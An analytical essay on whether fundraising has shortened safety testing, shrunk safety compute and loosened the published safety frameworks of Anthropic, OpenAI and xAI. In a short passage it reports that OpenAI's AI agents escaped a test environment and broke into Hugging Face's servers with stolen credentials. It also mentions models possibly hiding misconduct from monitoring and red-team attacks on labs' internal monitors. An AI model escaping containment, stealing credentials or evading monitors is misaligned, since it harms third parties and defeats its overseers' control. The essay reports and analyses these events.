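Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on June 9. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, told Fortune that the company released Fable 5 at that point because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic had submitted a draft S-1, the filing for an initial public offering, eight days before the release. The timing is consistent with Penn's explanation, but also with wanting a strong product on sale before investors looked closely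 at the business.

The American government then created something close to an experiment when it placed export controls on Fable 5, citing security concerns. The model was unavailable for about two weeks, until the start of July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The research group FutureSearch judged that most of Anthropic's business continued as before, because customers could still use its Opus and Sonnet models. FutureSearch's median forecast for Anthropic's listing stayed near mid-December, and Anthropic listed in November. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue beat the company's projection.

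Losing the best model for two weeks did little visible damage, which is evidence that a delay doesn't hold back all of a lab's revenue. A three-month delay could still do far more than six times as much damage, because rivals would have time to release something better.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

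The White House's early June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, had set up a voluntary scheme for such cases. Labs can give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before sharing them with other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by a lobbying firm. The industry's request suggests that labs see even a few extra weeks as a significant delay. The White House finalised the detailed framework in August but still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard to tell how much time federal testers get in practice.

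American policy has also reduced the time other testers have. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AISI, for reasons that remain unclear. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier models. Two weeks after that release, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI missed its usual chance to find problems before release, and investors had nothing to do with the White House's request.

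### How long outside evaluators had

The best figures on testing time come from the labs' system cards and the evaluators' reports. miclchen used Claude to collect them and spot-checked the results. The next table pairs each testing time with the nearest funding round, before or after. Anthropic's listing counts as a round, and the table adds three later releases, two of them from METR's list of its evaluations.

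| Model and release date | Outside evaluator's time | Nearest round by the same lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR: 6 days | 20 days later |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR: about a week | 7 days later |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days | 32 days later |
| o3, April 2025 | METR: 15 days to 3 weeks | 16 days earlier |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR: 3 weeks | 129 days earlier |
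| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo: under a week | 27 days earlier |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR: 2 weeks | 132 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI: 8 days | 80 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI: 3 working days | 7 days later |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | Under a month earlier |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Not published | About two weeks earlier |
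| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR: length not published | 87 days earlier |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR: length not published | 58 days later |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most types of serious risk. METR received GPT-5 exactly that long before its release and worked on it for three weeks. None of the other nine evaluations with a published length reached 20 business days. Anthropic described the testing arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice."

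The time outside testers get with new models hasn't shrunk steadily as labs' valuations have risen. METR had six days with OpenAI's models in September 2024 and three weeks in August 2025, even though OpenAI's valuation grew over that period. AISI's time with Anthropic's models was shortest for Opus 4.6, but the US government's testers had one week for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Labs don't always disclose how long outside testers had, and those that gave very little time have a reason not to.

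More testing time would not solve every problem. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and a version without its usual restrictions, which is more than many evaluators get. It still concluded that traditional evaluations before release cannot show whether future models have learned to hide misconduct from a lab's monitoring. OpenAI also had the legal right to block METR from publishing conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

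Labs also reply that they evaluate models continuously instead of relying on one burst of tests, and this reply has some support. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous inside a lab before any public release. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at both. A lab can schedule such work without changing a launch date, but it's a poor substitute for testing the finished model before customers can misuse it.

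### Release dates and round dates

At first sight, the table supports the idea that fundraising shortens tests. Four of the models came out in the five weeks before a round, and their evaluators all had a week or less. Of the other six models with published times, only Sonnet 4.5 gave evaluators that little time. If the five short tests were spread at random over the ten releases, the chance that all four pre-round models had one would be about 2%.

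However, the result is fragile. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each had eight days, so moving the cutoff for a short test from seven days to eight raises the chance to about 17%. Three of the four releases before a round also date from 2024 or early 2025, when OpenAI gave METR less time than it did later. And choosing a different evaluator changes the result, since METR had twelve days with o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview.

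Closeness in time between a release and a funding announcement is weak evidence anyway, because labs release models so often. Anthropic released at least a dozen between February 2025 and September 2026, or about one every six weeks, so a given funding announcement has about a one-in-six chance of falling within a week after a release. In the table, two of Anthropic's five share sales in 2025 and 2026 did so. The chance of at least two doing so by luck is about one in five.

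The date a funding round is announced may not show when it began to affect a release schedule, because investors negotiate for weeks or months beforehand and a lab can show them an unreleased model. A successful release could equally attract investors and so affect the timing of the round. Showing that a round shortened safety testing would require the original release plan, the date executives changed it, and their reasons.

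### OpenAI's code red

Reporters have described one such change. On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had recently launched Gemini 3, which topped industry rankings. OpenAI then moved the planned release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9, according to a report in The Verge that Sun (2025) cites. It launched the model on December 11.

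Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, which doesn't mention safety. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the release was a direct result of the code red. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI had nearly finished the model and the memo moved the date by only a week or two. None of these reports shows that OpenAI dropped a safety test.

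Press reports described the rush as a response to Google, but OpenAI also had a large funding round to prepare for, and a second-best model would have made the round harder to sell to investors. Altman seems to have worried more about losing users than about raising revenue quickly, because he also told staff to put off work on AI agents and on advertising, which could have brought in money soon. Investors were also counting on the number of users to keep growing.

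## Money, compute and staff for safety work

A lab can cut safety work without changing its release date or testing period, by moving chips or researchers to other work. It's hard to check whether large rounds have had this effect, because labs publish much more about how much they raise than about how they divide it.

### What the labs disclose

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how they use their compute. Anthropic gave its own numbers for one week in July 2026, when about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic called this a conservative estimate. It excludes projects that make models both safer and more capable, and the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, the filters that catch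 dangerous requests. Anthropic also warned that compute is an incomplete measure of safety effort, because safety research usually needs less of it than training a frontier model does.

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, Kahn reports. Six percent of that is about $580 million, not counting salaries. The estimate is rough because it applies the share from one week in July to the six months before it and assumes that both figures cover the same computers. Kahn gives the $9.7 billion as a single sum, and the S-1 probably doesn't split it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes other figures from the filing but uses the same 6% for safety. The filing may also understate Anthropic's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to make real sacrifices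 for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business.

OpenAI and xAI don't appear to have published a comparable share. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 list research and development as a single figure, $19.18 billion.

Outsiders rely on indirect measures of the resources labs give to safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The grades mostly reflect policies and openness, so a lab could raise its grade by publishing more documents without spending much more on safety.

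In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. A third of Anthropic's $9.7 billion would be $3.2 billion, more than five times the estimate above, although the proposal covers a wider range of work than Anthropic's 6% does.

### Why shares are hard to compare

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of how a lab might divide its compute: 64% for research that makes models more capable, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers, 21% for customer use, and 7% idle.

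If all the "other research" is safety research, this lab could truthfully report three different shares for safety: 4% of all compute, 5.9% of research compute (which is 68% of the total), or 8% of all compute if it also counts the classifiers. Two labs that use their compute in exactly the same way could therefore report 4% and 8%.

Work with two purposes is even harder to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think an exact classification isn't feasible, and would rather label safety work as capability work than make the opposite mistake. They want to limit capability research, so they want a definition that labs can't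 evade by renaming projects. But that definition makes a lab's safety effort look smaller than it is. A lab that wanted to impress regulators could instead count every mixed project as safety.

Audits would help with deliberate misreporting. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants labs to publish regular reports that outside auditors check. Dean and Larsen think good audits could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the safety research budget in their example. Such an audit could reveal that a lab had secretly doubled its capability research but might not reveal that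 it had halved its safety research.

### Share and amount

A falling share doesn't have to mean less safety work. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and gives 20% of them to safety. Its total compute then grows tenfold while the safety share falls to 5%. Safety compute rises from 20 units to 50, or 2.5 times as much:

**growth in safety compute = growth in total compute × new share / old share**

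The share would have to fall below 2% before safety research had less compute than it started with.

Gan estimates that Anthropic's compute spending doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so it roughly quadrupled in a year. If research compute grew at the same rate, safety compute also grew unless it made up more than 24% of research compute a year earlier. Anthropic has given figures for only one week, so outsiders can't tell whether safety's share is rising or falling, but the amount of safety compute has very likely increased.

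The amount a lab needs for safety work may be growing too. Some safety tasks stay about the same size, such as building a practice network that testers can reuse for the next model. But monitoring grows with the number of users, and experiments on the newest model need more compute as models get bigger. If each experiment needs ten times as much compute as before, the safety team in the example can run only a quarter as many experiments on the newest model, even though its compute has grown from 20 units to 50.

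A simple way to describe this is to let the compute that safety work needs grow as a power of the lab's total compute:

**growth in need = (growth in total compute)^*β***

If *β* is 0, safety work needs the same amount however large the lab becomes, so only the amount matters. If *β* is 1, the need grows as fast as total compute, and a falling share means the lab is meeting less of the need. In the example, the safety budget grows 2.5 times, which keeps up with the need only if *β* is about 0.4 or lower. Nobody has measured *β*, and it surely differs between tasks. The share is probably the better guide for monitoring and for tests on new models. The amount matters more for basic research that can use small models.

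Gan's mathematical model of a lab assumes that the share matters. Half of what the lab learns about safety needs no compute of its own, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share:

**speed of learning = ½ + ½ √(new share / old share)**

Under this formula, cutting the share from 20% to 5% slows learning by a quarter. If learning depended on the amount of safety compute instead, putting 2.5 inside the square root would make learning 29% faster. Whether the lab's decision looks harmful or helpful therefore depends on whether the formula uses the share or the amount of safety compute.

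In Gan's model, a share of compute used for safety early is worth more than the same share used late, because safety knowledge protects against every later danger. A lab that plans to raise money and grow quickly before paying for safety research would lose some of that benefit.

### What safety compute costs a lab

In its S-1, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. The opportunity cost of using an hour of it for safety work is the value of the best alternative use, which may be very different from the price. The next table shows three possibilities for compute that a lab has already agreed to buy for a dollar. The $1.50 price in the table is invented.

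| Situation | What the lab would otherwise do | Cost of using the compute for safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips are idle under a take-or-pay contract | Nothing | Almost nothing extra |
| Chips are scarce, but the lab can rent more for $1.50 | Avoid renting more | $1.50 |
| Chips are scarce, and there are none to rent | Serve more customers | The revenue it loses |

Anthropic's reported revenue of about $2 per dollar of compute is an average over all its compute, including compute used for research that earns nothing yet. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.28 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar spent serving them. At that rate, moving $580 million of compute from safety research to serving customers would have brought in almost $4 billion.

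The true cost was probably far lower, because the customers Anthropic turned away might have paid less than the ones it served, and because Anthropic could rent more chips. Anthropic states in the S-1 that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, and it has met the shortage with short-term compute contracts. The middle row of the table therefore best describes its position, and an extra hour of compute for safety research cost Anthropic about as much as an hour of expensive short-term compute.

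Large funding rounds can help safety work by easing competition for chips. When safety researchers and customers want the same chips, a lab with over $100 billion in cash can rent more. A lab that can't afford to do so has to choose between them, and it has a reason to favour customers because they bring in the money it needs.

There is little evidence that labs have had many idle chips, though Anthropic warns in its filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, and OpenAI might have had spare capacity when its revenue stalled in autumn 2026. But a lab whose latest model disappointed customers would probably give spare chips to the people training the next one. The idle 7% in Dean and Larsen's example consists of backup machines, broken machines and new racks that haven't started work, so safety researchers couldn't use most of it either.

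A lab can also take compute from capability research. At Anthropic in July, capability research used almost 16 times as much compute as safety research, if everything outside safety's 6% share counts as capability research. Moving about 6% of capability research's compute to safety would have doubled the compute for safety. Gan compares this option with taking the compute from customers. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous ability arrives, but it makes customers wait longer for better models. Gan estimates that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, that share is high enough to make capability research the better source.

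In this model, "cheaper" means only that customers lose less service, not that the share price suffers less. Executives who need the best AI model to justify their company's valuation could reasonably see capability research as the last thing to cut.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this work, spread over the four years.

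The words "to date" made the pledge a fixed amount of compute rather than a continuing share. In January 2026 Sarah Friar published figures showing that OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of the 2025 figure. OpenAI may have signed for more compute in 2023 than it was using, so the pledge could have been somewhat larger. Even so, OpenAI could have kept its pledge in full and ended up giving the team a very small share of its compute.

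Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had not kept its pledge to give its Superalignment team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. According to about six people familiar with the team, leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, although the team had never come close to using 20%. They also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the share. If OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, giving the team little in the first ten months wouldn't have broken the pledge, but it would have left the team short when it was trying to get started.

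Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly, told Fortune that the number of people there working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His count depends on whom he included.

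This is good evidence that a safety team can lose out on scarce compute despite a public promise. It's weaker evidence about fundraising, because OpenAI's run of very large rounds began five months after the team ended, and the team's problem in 2024 was that there weren't enough chips for everyone.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

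On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

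The three researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor what AI systems do, and the three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

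Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Chan reports nothing that connects the decision to fire the three safety researchers to investors. OpenAI had reasons to want good publicity, since it was trying to sell shares and news of its lower revenue figure had come out the day before, but the firings were bound to bring bad publicity.

Losing three people hardly changes the size of OpenAI's safety staff. The researchers were more worried that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made the remaining staff less willing to disagree openly. That would matter a great deal for outside evaluation, because METR can find problems faster if employees tell it where to look. A figure for safety spending wouldn't show that employees had stopped doing this.

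### Staffing at xAI

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A month earlier, CNN had reported that three employees with safety roles had recently left, shortly before people began using xAI's Grok model to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. One former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI. Musk responded to this kind of criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI, so the company doesn't need a separate safety department.

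A small safety department doesn't always mean little safety work, since engineers on other teams can build filters and run tests. But somebody has to design tests for rare dangers that product engineers wouldn't look for, and two or three people can't do much of that for a frontier model.

Musk's own view of safety departments was probably the main reason for these numbers. Lack of money doesn't explain them, because xAI raised about $30 billion between mid-2025 and January 2026, enough to hire hundreds of safety researchers if its executives had wanted them. Investor pressure isn't an obvious explanation either, because OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar pressure and employed many more safety researchers.

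### What large rounds have paid for

Frontier labs can spend more on safety than anyone else in the field. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AISI with partners, had £27 million in February 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. The $580 million estimate for Anthropic's safety compute in half a year is about sixteen times the size of that fund.

Money has let Anthropic replace some scarce human work with computing. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic planned to finish by January 2027 and finished on October 6, 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It checked the result by comparing the system with its rewards programmes from April to September. Anthropic chose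 the goal and judged its own success, so this isn't independent evidence. But the company finished an ambitious safety project early while preparing the largest stock market listing in history, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that fundraising deprives safety teams of resources.

Monitoring is also work that few small firms could afford. In August 2026 Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 conversations a week. Human reviewers see only the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000. With more chips, Anthropic can extend the automatic checks almost without limit, but it still needs people to decide what the worst cases mean.

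High valuations also create money for work outside the labs. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its foundation promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience," but did not publish how it would divide the money. In March 2026 the foundation expected to give at least $1 billion across all its causes over the following year. Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations shows that its share price can fund charities too. Some of that money will probably go to AI safety, since many early employees joined Anthropic because of it, but the donors can choose other causes.

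The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price, though, so a lower valuation would leave it with less to give away. Its safety committee can halt a release, but stopping a dangerous model could lower the valuation and so reduce the foundation's budget for making AI safer.

The case for large rounds is strongest when the alternative is a poorer lab building equally capable models. But investors don't fund labs mainly for safety, and a lab uses most of what it raises to make its models more capable. If a lab spent $10 billion from a round on research compute and divided it as Anthropic did in July, $600 million would go to safety research and $9.4 billion to everything else. The round would make the world safer only if the safety research reduced danger by more than the other $9.4 billion increased it.

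## Changes to published safety commitments

Outsiders seldom learn how a lab divides its chips, but they can read its safety framework and compare each version with the last. The framework is a published policy in which the lab names the risks it tests for and says what it will do if a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their frameworks since 2023, and each has loosened a promise that could have forced it to hold back a model while its rivals went ahead.

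### How a promise can resist financial pressure

Suppose a lab estimates a one-in-ten chance that its next model will be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Holding such a model back until the safeguards were good enough would cost $20 billion. Before anyone has tested the model, the expected cost of promising to wait is $2 billion. The promise may be worth more than that, because it attracts careful researchers and reassures customers and regulators. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the cost rises to $20 billion, but the executives have already publicly promised to wait.

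They can still change their minds, because a lab can rewrite its own framework. Let *C* be the cost of waiting, *B* what the lab would lose by going back on its word, and *S* the value the lab itself puts on avoiding the harm. It has a reason to keep the promise only if:

***B* + *S* > *C***

The cost of waiting rises with the lab's valuation. The low estimate for a three-month delay is 4.5% of the company's value. At that rate, waiting would have cost Anthropic $2.7 billion in March 2025, $17 billion in February 2026 and $67 billion at its listing. If *B* and *S* had stayed at a combined $10 billion, Anthropic would have kept the promise in 2025 but not a year later, even if nobody at the company cared any less about safety.

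But *B* and *S* probably grow as well, because a bigger lab has more staff and customers to lose and a more capable model can do more damage. Higher valuations weaken the promise only if the cost of waiting grows faster than *B* and *S*, and nobody has measured whether it does.

Rewriting a rule early usually does a lab less damage than breaking it later, when critics can point to a particular dangerous model. A lab that expects to reach a threshold therefore has a reason to move it beforehand. It may also have honest reasons, since a rule written for weak models can turn out to be badly designed.

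### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safety and security measures required at each. If the measures fell behind the models' capabilities, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models," according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer.

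In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short in the policy's first year. For example, it finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. The longer interval was less demanding but may well have produced better tests.

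In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic therefore no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard.

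On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, and said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set the threshold with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

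| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses training of more powerful models | Anthropic pauses only if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material |
| Safeguards for dangerous models | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic recommends some of them for the whole industry |
| Future safety work | Tied to capability levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
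| Evidence | Tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold | Risk Reports on all deployed models, with outside review in some cases |

The newsletter Memorandum describes the new condition for a pause and reports that independent evaluators thought it much harder to meet. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's leadership decides whether both parts of the condition hold. Under this rule, a lab in second place need not pause, however dangerous its model is, while pausing would require the leading lab to give up the lead that helped justify its share price.

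Anthropic blamed its competitors and the lack of regulation for the changes to its commitments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead," according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Firstpost reports that a statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation of the sector. Anthropic also argues in the policy that the world could become less safe if careful developers stop and careless ones continue. Some of the old requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable governments, had looked impossible for one company to meet.

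This is a serious argument, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is most useful when rivals are not pausing, because that is when a lab most wants to continue. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outside observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

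Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct on safety, included the loss of Anthropic's pause promise in a list of complaints in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. Amodei also pointed to safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos.

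Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and some of the changes made it stricter. Version 3.2, in April, let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 had clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which added no obligation.

By April Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. It also met the Roadmap goal for the automated attack system early. Money can help with goals like these because they require staff and computing power. The old promise could have required Anthropic to wait, and a large funding round does little to make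 waiting easier.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document." Under that version, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk." Since April 15, 2025, it has been willing to consider releasing a "high risk" model if it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, according to Fortune (2025).

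This part of the change is smaller than it looks from the labels. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI added safeguards, while "high" now describes what a model could do without them. A model with dangerous knowledge and excellent filters might therefore have passed under either version.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

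The reasoning is that if criminals can already get help from one model, withholding another prevents little extra harm. This argument is stronger for a single piece of information than for an ability such as hacking, where a second model gives attackers more capacity and another set of filters to try. The clause also lets the least careful lab influence everyone else. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 80%, the requirement to stay ahead of the rival would allow OpenAI to fall to 81%. Most of the protection would then depend on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

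OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company revised the framework to focus more sharply on the most important risks, strengthen the requirements for reducing them, and give clearer guidance on how to test models and disclose the results. The company also stopped treating persuasion and manipulation as risks to assess before release, and planned to handle them through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but says it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

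In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond the law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, which is tiny compared with the cost of a delay. Calvin complains that Anthropic's legal framework is weaker than its RSP and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended that framework, too, as necessary for flexibility.

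OpenAI soon had to apply its most serious category. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. By September, Astra was part of its pitch to investors. The quick disclosure suggests that the framework influenced OpenAI's actions, although the same test results also served as advertising for the model's coding ability.

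### xAI's late framework

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out when it missed the deadline. The finished version appeared on August 20, six weeks after the release of Grok 4.

Some of xAI's rules were numerical, unlike many of its competitors' rules. For instance, xAI would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a public test called MASK. Outsiders can check a limit like this and would easily notice any later change to it, but this one is very lenient.

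### Revisions and funding rounds

| Change | Date | Nearest large share sale by the same lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | April 15, 2025 | $40bn, 15 days earlier |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard | May 14, 2025 | $3.5bn, about ten weeks earlier |
| xAI finishes its framework | August 20, 2025 | $5bn plus debt, about seven weeks earlier |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | February 24, 2026 | $30bn, 12 days earlier |
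| Anthropic revises its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | May 26, 2026 | $65bn, the same month |

Labs made nearly all these changes after securing their money, so the changes weren't last-minute attempts to close a deal. The labs could have told investors about their plans beforehand, or waited to publish unpopular news until the money was in. As with release dates, some overlap with funding rounds is likely due to chance, since Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

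The person who led the rewrite for version 3.0 had been pushing for it for about a year, since around the time Anthropic was raising $3.5 billion. The $30 billion round therefore probably didn't prompt the idea, although the company's growth over that year could have made its executives more willing to accept it.

### Pacing the Frontier

Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded frontier labs in more than one country agreed to stop "under the same conditions." The following month, researchers at OpenAI signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem they wanted to solve, which is that each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race even though they might all prefer that everyone slow down.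 Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that labs might "have to pace the rate of AI development."

Labs that promise to slow down only if others do avoid the risk of stopping alone, but they must be able to check that their rivals have slowed too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) therefore proposed, as a first step, that outside evaluators work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whether or not others followed. Limits on the speed of progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually between governments. He wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe and let evaluators confirm it, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce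 the danger.

Anthropic filed its S-1 the following month. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and the essay supports that interpretation.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that using AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan Mowshowitz sees in the filing, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all." Anthropic's message to investors therefore sounds quite different from its message to the public. The two are compatible, because a lab can believe it will lose if only its rivals automate their research and still want a law that slows every lab down.

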